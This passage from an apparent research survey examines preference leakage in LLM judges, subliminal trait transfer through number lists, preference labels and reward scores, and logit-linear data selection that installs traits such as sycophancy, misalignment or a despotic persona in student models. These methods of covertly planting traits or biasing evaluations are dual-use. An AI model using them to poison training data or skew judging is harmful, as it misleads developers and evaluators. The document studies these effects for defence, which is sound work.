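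If $a$ is the win rate that GPT-4o gives its own student, $b$ is the win rate that Gemini gives the same student, and there are no ties, the score simplifies to

$$\text{score} = \frac{a-b}{4m(1-m)}, \qquad m = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

For evenly matched students, the denominator is 1 and the score equals the gap between the two judges' win rates. In one AlpacaEval comparison, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% and Gemini gave it 36.8%, a gap of 18.3 points and a score of 18.4%. When the students are unevenly matched, the score is higher than the gap. For example, win rates of 30% and 10% differ by 20 points but give a score of 31%.

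The score measures how far two judges disagree in favor of their own students. It doesn't show which judge is biased or whether the disagreement is unjustified. If GPT-4o rates thorough answers highly and its student has learned to write them, the score counts GPT-4o's high ratings as leakage even where people would agree with them.

### A pair with almost no leakage

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes six pairs of judges. The table gives the average score over the two benchmarks.

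| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The average over all six pairs is about 10% for Mistral and 13% for Qwen. The figure people are most likely to quote, 23.6%, comes from the Mistral pair with the most leakage, and Li and colleagues used that pair for most of their follow-up experiments. Scores were stable across repeated runs, but rewording the judges' instructions raised this pair's Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7% and the GPT-4o and Llama pair's from −1.5% to 4.5%.

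The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama means that writing a student's training data does not by itself make a model favor the student. The table is roughly consistent with Gemini strongly favoring its own students, GPT-4o and Claude mildly favoring theirs, and Llama not favoring its own at all, although the score for Gemini and Claude is lower than this account predicts. Three human annotators also compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their majority verdicts, Gemini was again the most biased toward its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

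So does a larger study with human scores. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts and had three trained people rate each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness. The same nine models also rated all the answers. The researchers then fitted, in simplified form,

$$\text{judge's score} = c + \beta h + \gamma\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{relative's answer}]$$

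Here $h$ is the human score, each bracket equals 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise, and $c$ accounts for differences in leniency between judges. A positive $\gamma$ means a judge overrates its own answers compared with human scores, and a positive $\lambda$ means it overrates answers from other models in its family. GPT and Claude judges overrated answers from their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

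If GPT-4o favors its students and Llama has no bias, their joint score should still be somewhat above zero. Noise could explain the difference, but Llama could also share some of GPT-4o's preferences. That possibility matters for anyone who checks one AI judge against another, because two judges that overrate the same student equally produce a leakage score of zero.

### How close the relation has to be

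For the inheritance test, Li and colleagues had the Mistral students that had learned from GPT-4o and Gemini write answers, then trained new Mistral models on those answers. The original teachers judged these second-generation students. For the family tests, the researchers kept the original students and replaced the judges with other GPT and Gemini models.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
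|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts as before | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Nearly all the leakage remained after the second round of copying. Developers often train on datasets of mixed and poorly documented origin, so GPT-4o could favour a student whose developers don't know that any of their data derives from GPT-4o text. When the researchers mixed one teacher's answers with text from people or other models, leakage rose steadily with that teacher's share, starting from 10%, the smallest share they tested.

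The drop within families, from 8.9% to 2.8%, is harder to interpret because the judges from a different series, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker than the teachers. A judge that often guesses will give both students win rates near 50%, which lowers the score whatever the judge's preferences. Some of the drop could therefore reflect poor judging rather than a more distant relation.

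Most studies of judges rating answers from related models find some favoritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured small family effects, but most models had average scores between 0.9 and 1, so small effects could change their ranking. For example, the favoritism that judges showed toward their own answers was about as large as the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Controlling for answer length barely changed the estimates.

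Pombal and colleagues used a test of following precise instructions, where a program can check the answers. All 12 of their judges favoured their own family at least slightly. The ratio of errors favouring related models to errors favouring unrelated models ranged from 1.01 to 1.34, but it was clearly above 1 for only three judges.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a medical evaluation where eight judges ranked eight anonymous answers. Judges placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did. For a judge's own answer alone, the figure was 1.22. The researchers caution that the family average includes the judge's own answer. But if judges had favored only that answer, averaging it with the family's other answer should have roughly halved the effect.

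### Written answers and bare labels

All the leakage so far came from imitation. An experiment in which GPT-4o and Gemini supplied only preference labels is more relevant to AI feedback. Li and colleagues first trained Mistral 7B on human-written answers. They then had each teacher label the same pairs of sampled answers, one pair for each of a set of UltraFeedback prompts, and trained one student on each set of labels with DPO. They also tried in-context learning, where the student sees four of the teacher's answers in its prompt but isn't trained on them.

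| What the student got from the teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to imitate | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Labels only, through DPO | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

Labels alone produced slightly more than a fifth of the leakage that imitation did, and part of that may be chance. If the two judges disagree on about three questions in ten, the sampling error is around two points on each benchmark, so 7.7% is probably a real effect and 2.7% might not be. Either figure could also change with the wording of the judges' instructions.

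Li and colleagues connect the low figure to earlier findings that training on pairs leads to less memorization than imitation does. A simpler explanation is that a label carries far less information about the labeler than a written answer does. Capable labelers also agree on many pairs. If GPT-4o and Gemini gave the same label 80% of the time, the students trained on their labels would learn the same preferences from four-fifths of the data, and only the rest could make them differ. The students trained by imitation had no answers in common except any that happened to match.

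The ratio between 23.6% and 5.2% is specific to this setup. The researchers don't report how far each kind of training moved the students, so a longer DPO run might leak more. The description also omits which models wrote the labeled answers. If the labeler wrote some of them, DPO becomes partly imitation, and leakage should fall between the two figures.

In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B as a judge that compares answers, using labels and written explanations from GPT-4. GPT-4 had also written some of the answers in the training pairs. They trained another copy on GPT-3.5's labels and explanations for the same pairs. They then tested both judges on pairs in which another model had written the better answer and GPT-4, instructed to wander off topic or include errors, had written the worse one.

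Before this training, Mistral 7B chose the better answer 32.2% of the time. The copy taught by GPT-3.5 did so 26.9% of the time, and the copy taught by GPT-4 18.2%. The GPT-4-taught judge matched human preferences slightly more often than the other on two ordinary benchmarks, so it wasn't worse in general. It had apparently learned to overrate GPT-4's answers, a kind of transfer that researchers studying self-preference usually have to infer. But GPT-4 had been told to write these bad answers, so the judge may also have been fooled by their polish, as it would have been whichever model wrote them.

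Here too, the judges seem to have picked up more from the text of the explanations than from the labels. The researchers repeated the training using only pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same answer, so that the two copies differed only in the explanations they learned from. The gap shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0 on one dataset but grew from 6.1 to 7.3 on another. The researchers also tried to repair the GPT-4-taught judge with help from GPT-3.5. Filtering out doubtful labels raised its accuracy on the test from 18.2% to 27.4%, rewriting the explanations raised it to 33.5%, and doing both raised it to 39.1%.

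### What the judges respond to

Leakage doesn't seem to depend on a judge being able to identify its own student's answers. Li and colleagues showed each judge two answers and asked which came from a model trained on its data. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time and Gemini 44.2%, both close to chance. Llama was right only 29.8% of the time, well below chance, so something in the text evidently swayed it toward the wrong student.

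The three students' answers differ in detectable ways. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, learned to identify which student had written an answer and was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A judge can presumably respond to these differences without being able to name their source, much as it can favor familiar text without recognizing it as its own.

Li and colleagues tested which regularities matter by having Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge in place of Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

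| Answers shown to the judges | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

The researchers conclude that style and format account for much of the leakage. For GPT-4o and Gemini, though, changing the wording alone lowered the score by 6.3 points. Any rewrite by Qwen3 replaces some of the original voice with Qwen3's, so part of the reduction may have little to do with the targeted feature. Compared with the reworded answers, removing style lowered the score by only a further 2.2 points for GPT-4o and Gemini, and by 3.6 for Llama and Gemini. About half or more of the original leakage remained in every case, and it could come from content, such as which points an answer covers, or from style that the rewriting missed.

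Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions, where answers are right or wrong, and higher on programming and writing questions.

### Correcting a related judge

To test remedies, Li and colleagues collected human-labeled comparisons that included answers from models related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, two early open chat models. They measured a judge's *error bias*, which is how often it wrongly picked the GPT-4 relative when people preferred the unrelated model's answer, minus how often it wrongly rejected the relative when people preferred the relative's answer. Without any remedy, the error bias was 17.8 percentage points.

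Warning the judge about the bias left the error bias at 18.3, and paraphrasing left it at 18.7. Reasoning step by step lowered it slightly, to 15.6. Estimating one overall bias from a separate set of examples and subtracting it from every verdict raised the error bias to 20.7. Only contextual calibration, which estimates the bias separately for each kind of case from similar held-out examples, helped much, reducing the error bias to 7.3.

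The failure of paraphrasing is hard to reconcile with the rewriting experiment, where a similar treatment cut leakage by up to half, though the two experiments used different students and measures. The paper also doesn't report how an unrelated judge would score on the same pairs. AI judges in general may overrate some qualities of Vicuna's answers, in which case some of the 17.8 points would not be leakage.

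The more obvious precaution is to evaluate with a judge that had no part in the training. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) builds a ranking system on this rule. The paper limits the term "leakage-free" to its experimental framework and does not extend it to the text on which the models were pretrained. Separation also offers less protection if models from different companies have similar preferences.

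### Signs of leakage in practice

The evidence from public leaderboards is weak. Li and colleagues compared the ranks of 41 models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, with their ranks on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher with the GPT-4 judge, or four places in total, and the two sites also use different questions. Vicuna's training conversations came from ChatGPT, largely from GPT-3.5, so it is only distantly related to the judge. In the controlled experiment, this kind of distant relation produced a leakage score of only 2.8%.

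A small test with models from 2026 found no consistent leakage. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, trained two eight-billion-parameter models to coach dental hygiene students, using 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude-written data, the scores it gave should have risen relative to those given by GPT-6.1 Sol as the training set grew. On correctness, its relative scores rose by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the model built on Qwen3, but fell by 0.053 for the one built on IBM's Granite. None of the seven measures moved clearly in the predicted direction for both models.

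This is only mild evidence against leakage in newer models. Claude wrote every example in even the smallest training set, and 1,000 examples may be enough to teach a style, in which case adding more would change little. The judges also scored each answer separately, and many scores were at or near the maximum, so a slight preference would have been hard to detect. No dental experts graded the answers.

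### The case for imitation, reconsidered

Sharma and colleagues found that models trained to imitate GPT-4 did at least as well as models trained to imitate GPT-3.5 and then trained on GPT-4's preference labels. GPT-4 was also the judge. If leakage works as Li and colleagues measured it, GPT-4 would have overrated both groups, but the GPT-4 imitators by more.

On AlpacaEval, the leakage score was 18.4% for imitation and 2.7% for labels. If each of the two judges contributes half of the gap between them, GPT-4o raised the win rate of an imitating student by about nine points and that of a label-trained student by between one and two. The judge's favouritism could then account for a lead of seven or eight points for imitation. This is a rough inference from a different experiment. Sharma and colleagues used older models and compared every student with a fixed OpenAI model instead of with each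 other. Their label-trained students also had an advantage, because they had trained on the judge's preferences. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude, as the researchers did in some runs, doesn't remove the problem, because Claude then both wrote the imitated answers and judged the result.

Leakage is less likely to have distorted their other main finding, that labels added little when GPT-4 was also the teacher. Both groups of students in that comparison had learned from GPT-4's text, so leakage should have raised both scores, though perhaps not equally.

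Most of the other trials of labels were better protected against favouritism by the judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues relied on human evaluators for their main results, and Xu and colleagues used Claude to judge student models trained on GPT-4o's labels. Geng and colleagues, who found that preference training could beat imitation, mostly used tests that don't depend on a judge's preferences. If GPT-4 overrated the models trained by imitation in the earlier study, that could help explain why its result conflicts with theirs.

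Checking this would require no new training if the students' answers still exist. GPT-4, Claude and a group of people could each compare the GPT-4 imitators with the label-trained students on the same 805 instructions. If the imitators' lead is much larger with GPT-4 as judge than with the other two, leakage inflated the original result. Human judges are needed because GPT-4 and Claude could agree simply because they have similar preferences. If people also prefer the imitators by the original margin, Sharma and colleagues' conclusion holds despite their choice of judge.

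## Experiments that plant a trait in the labeler

In the leakage experiment by Li, Sun and colleagues, students trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's labels did slightly better when their own labeler judged them. But both labelers have many preferences, and the experiment couldn't show which ones the students had picked up. Other researchers have since given a labeler a specific trait, such as a love of elephants, and had it rank text unrelated to that trait. Because they chose the trait, they know what to look for in the student.

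### Subliminal learning

These experiments build on *subliminal learning*, the name Cloud and colleagues gave in 2025 to an effect they reported, in which a student model picks up a trait by imitating text that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love cats" and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student to imitate the rest, without the instruction. For some animals, the student then names the teacher's favorite as its own more often than before.

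The student apparently has to be the same model as the teacher, or a closely related one. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of seminar slides, quotes the original result that number lists from GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. So the lists don't seem to encode the trait in a form that any model could learn. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on an MIT lecture, suggest that the training amplifies tendencies the student already had.

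The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. They trained one student with Qwen's standard system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation). When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. Without the prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights on their 10,000 examples, though full training can still pass on a trait if it uses far more data and a suitable learning rate.

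### Ranking number lists

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone can pass on a trait in this way. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, the student, wrote five continuations of each number list, and a second copy served as the judge. For each continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$, the researchers calculated how much likelier the judge found it when told to love cats than when told only to be a helpful assistant:

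$$\Delta s(y) = \log p_{\text{cat}}(y\mid x) - \log p_{\text{neutral}}(y\mid x)$$

The researchers used the continuation with the highest $\Delta s$ as the preferred answer and the one with the lowest as the rejected answer. They trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They trained a control student on pairs ranked by a judge whose instructions mentioned no animal.

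The earlier formula for the ideal student suggests why this could work. If $\Delta s$ were the reward and the penalty strength were 1, the ideal student would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{cat}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{neutral}}(y\mid x)}$$

The student and the judge are the same model, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{neutral}}$ cancel and leave $p_{\text{cat}}$. The ideal student would write number lists just as a cat-loving Qwen would, and such lists passed on the trait in the original experiments. Real training only approximates this, because each pair includes only the two extremes out of five.

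After training each student, the researchers asked it five-option multiple-choice questions about its favorite animal. The first three columns of numbers compare each student with the control. The paper gives no unit, but the numbers come from the normalized log-probabilities of the five options, so they are most likely percentage points.

| Animal | Imitating a biased teacher | DPO, normal labels | DPO, swapped labels | Gap, normal to swapped | Gap after a second DPO round |
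|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +6.5 | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | +1.4 | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | +4.6 | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The gap is between two students that training pushed in opposite directions, so it will tend to be larger than the effect of one biased judge. Compared with the control, labels had about the same effect as imitation for cats, a much larger effect for lions, and almost no effect for pandas.

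Magistrali and colleagues describe this as a channel of one bit per comparison. The judge can convey more than that, because its scores also determine which two of the five lists form the pair. There are 20 ways to pick a winner and a loser from five lists, or just over four bits.

The claim in the paper's abstract that the effect strengthens over repeated rounds holds only for SFT on the preferred lists, where the gap grew from 1.2 to 1.9 for cats, from 2.3 to 3.7 for lions and from 1.4 to 1.9 for pandas. With DPO, which had larger effects for cats and lions in the first round, all three gaps shrank in the second round.

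A more realistic test used the judge's verdict alone, as with an ordinary labeler, without subtracting a neutral version of it. The judge saw two lists, was told to choose the one that "better reflects your inner preferences", and answered with a letter. If the trait had transferred, the student trained on these labels should have favored the animal more than the student trained on swapped labels. It did so on none of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The researchers also tried a judge that had picked up the trait from a biased teacher's numbers and was still told to love the animal. The share rose to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but was only 2% for cats.

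The 0% in the first of these results is a large difference between two students in the wrong direction, though Magistrali and colleagues read it as a failure to transmit the preference. The printed margins of error exactly match those calculated from 50 independent questions, so they don't account for differences between training runs. *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* warns that fine-tuning on any data at all is likely to shift a model's answer to a question like "What is your favorite tree?" Such drift could explain the reversed results and perhaps part of the positive ones.

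### Paired runs with reinforcement learning

To separate the trait from drift, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B students in pairs. The students wrote lists of either invented words or decimal numbers, and GRPO compared eight lists at a time. Each list's reward was the log-likelihood the judge assigned to it. The judge was the student's own starting model, given a favorite animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning. Kim and Choi used the judge's full score. Subtracting a neutral judge's score, as Magistrali and colleagues did, would have removed 96 to 99.6% of the judge's effect in this design.

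Each run had a twin with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. Kim and Choi measured each student's *margin* on 40 test items, which is the log-probability of one animal's name minus that of the other. After 80 training steps, they computed

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta B_1 - \Delta B_2\big)$$

where $\Delta B_1$ is the change in the margin under the judge that prefers the first animal and $\Delta B_2$ is the change under the other judge. A positive $S$ means that each student moved toward its own judge's animal relative to its twin.

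One set of Llama runs shows why the twin is necessary. The student's margin for sloths over lemurs fell by 0.59 under a judge that favored sloths and by 0.77 under a judge that favored lemurs. Most of the change therefore did not depend on which animal the judge favored, and $S$ was +0.09. Without the twin, the sloth judge would have seemed to have reduced its student's preference for sloths. Across the experiment, the change that twins shared varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the part that depended on the judge.

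Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its trait, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 cells. They dropped two cells because fewer than half of the starting model's lists followed the format. Of the remaining 46, 17 showed transfer at a false-discovery rate of 5%, meaning that about one in twenty such findings should be false. One more came close, at 5.6%. All 18 effects were in the direction of the judge's trait, and six came from number lists, which can't contain words.

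The result looks real. By a looser test, 22 cells moved with the judge and two against it, when about two false positives would be expected in each direction. Many cells received additional pairs of runs, and in these alone the estimate was positive in 27 of 35 cells. One cell had a leak, because Qwen's word lists there often included words like "squishy" and "gooey", and the judge that preferred slugs rewarded them. The other 17 results hold without that cell.

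The effects are small, however. The average $S$ in the 18 cells was 0.035, and since $S$ is half the difference between the twins, the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between them by a factor of

$$e^{2 \times 0.035} \approx 1.07$$

If one twin found the two names equally likely, the other would split about 51.7 to 48.3.

### How scores for numbers can move an animal preference

GRPO makes a list more likely if it scores above its group's average. Because a model uses the same weights for everything it writes, making one list more likely also slightly changes the probability of other text, including the names of animals. This side effect is presumably meaningless for most lists, but one list may nudge the student toward "elephant" and another toward "tiger".

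Let $k$ be the size of this nudge for a given list, with positive values favoring "elephant". Let $d$ be half the difference between the standardized scores that an elephant-loving judge and a tiger-loving judge give the list. The first training step then changes $S$ by roughly

$$\Delta S \;\propto\; \sum_{\text{lists}} d \cdot k$$

This sum is in effect a covariance. It is positive if the lists that the elephant judge favors tend to be those that push the student toward "elephant". With four lists and made-up numbers, it could look like this:

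| List | Nudge toward "elephant" ($k$) | Judges built on the student's model ($d$) | Judges built on another model ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +0.2 | +0.15 |
| B | −1 | +0.1 | −0.15 |
| C | +1 | −0.1 | −0.15 |
| D | −2 | −0.2 | +0.15 |
| Sum of $d \cdot k$ | | +0.6 | 0 |

The judges in each pair disagree about the lists equally strongly on average, but only the first pair shifts the student, because its disagreements happen to align with the nudges.

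Kim and Choi break the process into four stages. In *emission*, the judge's animal has to change the judge's scores by more than scores ordinarily vary between copies of the same judge. This happened in 45 of the 46 cells. With invented words, judges favored strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal shifted the judge's preference toward larger or smaller values, but ranking the animals by this shift gave an order unrelated to their real sizes.

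*Absorption* is the alignment between $d$ and $k$. Kim and Choi measured it before training and found that, when averaged over several versions of each judge, it correlated with transfer at 0.49. Absorption is therefore a useful predictor but far from a decisive one, and the cell with the strongest positive alignment in the experiment showed no clear transfer.

*Transfer* is the cumulative effect of these nudges over the 80 steps. The student keeps changing, so its lists and their nudges change too. In some cells the alignment reversed partway through. Late in training, the sign of the alignment matched the sign of the final $S$ in 51 of 102 pairs of runs, the rate expected by chance.

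*Behavior* is whether the shift shows in the student's answers, and the animal experiments offer little evidence that it does. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells and saw a possible change in two, one of which wasn't among the 18 with established transfer. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A student can become more likely to say a name in one form, such as lowercase, without becoming more likely to say it in the form a direct answer would use.

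Much of the effect seems to come from having an animal's name in the judge's prompt or training data, and it isn't clear that the judge's liking for the animal is passed on. When Kim and Choi replaced "You love X" with "You hate X", the judge still ranked the lists in much the same direction. They also fine-tuned judges on comparisons that always named both animals, so that only the preference differed. These judges learned the preference but did not pass it on in three cells where the original judges had.

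### Removing the judges' disagreement

Kim and Choi also intervened on the reward. In two cells, they had both judges score every list and split the scores into a shared part $c$, the average of the two, and a part $s$, half the difference between them. They then trained on

$$r = c + \alpha s$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the original reward. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the judges' disagreement, and doing so eliminated the transfer. $S$ fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. The students moved about as far from their starting point as before, so weaker training doesn't explain the drop.

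I would expect almost any sound paired design to give this result, because at $\alpha = 0$ the twins receive identical rewards, so any difference between them is due to chance.

The intervention confirms that the measurement works, but the more informative test is $\alpha = 2$, which doubles the disagreement. In that test, $S$ rose to 0.118 in the first cell and fell to 0.045 in the second, but neither change was statistically clear with eight pairs of runs.

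In another variation, more relevant to ordinary labels, Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that kept only their order. Transfer did not change detectably in the same two cells, so the trait can pass through a ranking alone.

### Judges built on other models

A judge from the other model family still emitted the trait in 45 of 46 cells, about as strongly as before, but none of those cells showed established transfer. Neither did any of the 16 combinations that Kim and Choi trained with eight-billion-parameter judges, including judges from the student's own family. Given the same lists, these judges expressed their animal through different lists than the student's own judge did. Their disagreements correlated with those of the student's own judge at no more than 0.12. In the made-up example, the correlation between the two pairs of judges is zero.

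The experiments may have missed transfer between families, since that comparison used eight pairs of runs per cell, while every established same-model result rests on at least 16. Pooled over all cells, though, the same-model effect was clearly larger. There was also weak evidence of transfer between families with invented words. All judges favor invented words that share letters with their animal's name, and in the Qwen cells the small effects of the other family's judges followed this shared cue.

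Leakage similarly falls as judge and teacher become more distantly related, but the effect here requires a much closer relationship between models. Leakage still occurred between different models in the same series, whereas a Llama 8B judge had no detectable effect on a Llama 1B student.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that a developer might worry about. One judge's instruction began "You love being harsh", and the paired judge's instruction replaced "harsh" with "gentle". Other pairs contrasted rude with polite and persuasive with neutral. The students again wrote only number or word lists. There were 12 cells, with 40 pairs of runs in each.

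At the end of training, six of the 12 cells showed established shifts in how the student described its own manner, four toward the judge's manner and two away from it. In one of the latter two, Qwen with number lists and the rude judge, the student was less inclined to call itself rude than its twin was. The clearest shift toward the judge was in Qwen with word lists and the harsh judge, where the average shift was 0.95 times the spread between pairs of runs.

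These shifts sometimes carried over to the students' answers to separate questions about their own manner. In three cells, all with Qwen, the choices implied by the students' probabilities shifted in the judge's direction by up to one percentage point. Kim and Choi call this a safety risk in standard GRPO. But a student that is one percentage point more likely to describe itself as harsh may not treat users any differently.

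The researchers suggest screening a judge before training by measuring emission and absorption on the student's own text. In these 12 cells, the three with the weakest alignment never showed transfer, and the other nine all started in the predicted direction. Two of those nine had reversed by the end, so such a screen could flag a risky judge but couldn't reliably predict the direction in which its student would end up shifting.

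### How ordinary pairs can install a trait

Number lists are unusual training data. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) produced hidden effects with real preference data instead and proposed a general explanation for them.

They start from the observation that an instruction changes a model's probabilities even for text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Told to answer in Spanish, a model may still find one of two English answers relatively more likely than it did before. For a pair with preferred answer $r^+$ and rejected answer $r^-$, the size of this change is

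$$w = \log\frac{P(r^+\mid p, s)}{P(r^-\mid p, s)} - \log\frac{P(r^+\mid p)}{P(r^-\mid p)}$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $s$ is the instruction. This is the $\Delta s$ of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, so it is the same quantity that Magistrali and colleagues used. They used it to decide which list should win. Aden-Ali and colleagues leave the existing labels alone and use it to decide which pairs to keep, a method they call *logit-linear selection*. A student then trains on the highest-scoring pairs, without the instruction.

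The explanation rests on an approximate regularity in language models, which the researchers call log-linearity:

$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \langle \psi(p, r),\, \phi(s) \rangle$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a vector for the instruction and $\psi(p,r)$ is a vector for the prompt and answer. If the approximation holds, every instruction corresponds to a direction, and $w$ measures how far a preference pair points in that direction. Most pairs have a small positive or negative component along any given direction. Keeping only the pairs with positive components makes those components add up.

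A rough calculation shows how much the number of pairs matters. Suppose each selected pair pushes the student along the "Spanish" direction by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so that no single pair would look suspicious. Over 100 pairs, the expected total push is 2, which is too small to detect against a standard deviation of 10. Over 25,000 pairs, the expected total is 500, and the standard deviation is only about 158.

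Shetty, one of the paper's researchers, describes the main experiments in the lecture slides *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (2026). The team used OLMo 2 7B to score the pairs in Tülu 2.5, a standard preference dataset, and kept the top tenth. For animal traits, they removed every example that mentioned the animal, and for foreign languages, they kept only English text. One student model trained on the selected pairs answered a question about household budgets with a warning about "the elephant in the bushes". Others answered in a language absent from their training pairs or took on the persona of a despotic ruler.

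*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied the same method to sycophancy and misalignment. A one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 selected 25,000 of 740,000 candidate pairs, or about 3%.

Unlike the traits in number lists, these effects carry over to students from other model families, possibly because ordinary text has more meaning for models to share. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers had a biased teacher write normal-looking answers to open-ended prompts. Training on those answers moved Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Gemma 3 4B toward the teacher's favorite leader, place or religion. The researchers concede that this isn't strictly subliminal, because the text retains faint associations with the target. Training could also produce a preference for the wrong target, as when pro-Stalin data led to a fondness for Lenin. One comment on the post suggests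 that each training example changes a model slightly, and that the changes from ordinary text agree across models while those from number strings seem not to.

Log-linearity may also help explain why size-based pairs made Olmo 3 more sycophantic in the experiments by Blank, Ying and colleagues. Nobody had selected the data for sycophancy, but the pairing rule made the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in a consistent direction.

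### From toy traits to working pipelines

The planted-trait experiments make it easy for a trait to affect the labels. One list of random numbers is no better than another, so little besides the labeler's quirks can decide which one it prefers. In real preference data, the answers differ in accuracy, clarity and length, and those differences should decide most labels. An animal preference is also unusual because nothing else in the training counteracts it. A labeler that slightly prefers harsh answers would usually have instructions that reward politeness, and the harshness would be visible in the answers and count against them.

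The scoring method also matters. Both studies scored texts mainly by the likelihood the judge assigned them, whereas developers normally ask for a verdict or a rubric score. A verdict depends on how the judge understands the question, which may filter out much of the information in the raw likelihood. The only test with verdicts gave inconsistent results, and it asked the judge for its "inner preferences", which a sensible labeling prompt would not do.

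Most developers also wouldn't meet the same-model condition, since they usually choose a labeler that is larger than the student or comes from another company. The main exceptions are self-rewarding training, where a model scores its own answers, and setups like that of Lee, Phatale and colleagues, who used the student's starting checkpoint as the labeler. If hidden traits pass through scores in practice, they most likely do so in these cases. But such a labeler would mostly strengthen traits that its student already has, because the two begin as the same model. A new trait would have to come from the labeler's prompt or from extra training that the student didn't share.

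The effect of model size is harder to predict. The students in the two labeling studies had between one and seven billion parameters, and Magistrali and colleagues note that subliminal learning by imitation is weaker in small open models than in OpenAI's larger ones. Experiments with small students could therefore understate the influence of the labels. But the largest judges Kim and Choi tried had no detectable influence on smaller students, and none of these studies paired a large judge with an equally large student.

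Logit-linear selection is the more realistic concern, because it works on ordinary answers and across model families. However, someone must score the data for a particular trait and discard most of it. An AI labeler doesn't do this on purpose, but many pipelines drop pairs when the labeler is unsure or a reward model ranks them low. It is unclear whether such filters ever favor a trait strongly enough to matter.

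A closer test would combine the strengths of these designs. Two copies of a capable labeler, one told to value harshness and the other gentleness, would judge pairs of the same real answers under a normal labeling prompt. The researchers would discard every pair in which tone could have decided the label, train several students from different families on each set, and compare how those students treat users. If the two sets led to different behavior even in students unrelated to the labeler, hidden transfer would be a practical problem for AI feedback in general. If they did so only in students built on the labeler's own model, choosing an unrelated labeler would be an easy and fairly complete remedy.

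## Audits of AI-labelled datasets and reward models

Auditors work from released data and models, with no planted trait to look for and no control over how the data was produced. They measure what a reward model favors, compare that with what people favor, and search the training data for the source of the model's preferences.

### Changing one feature at a time

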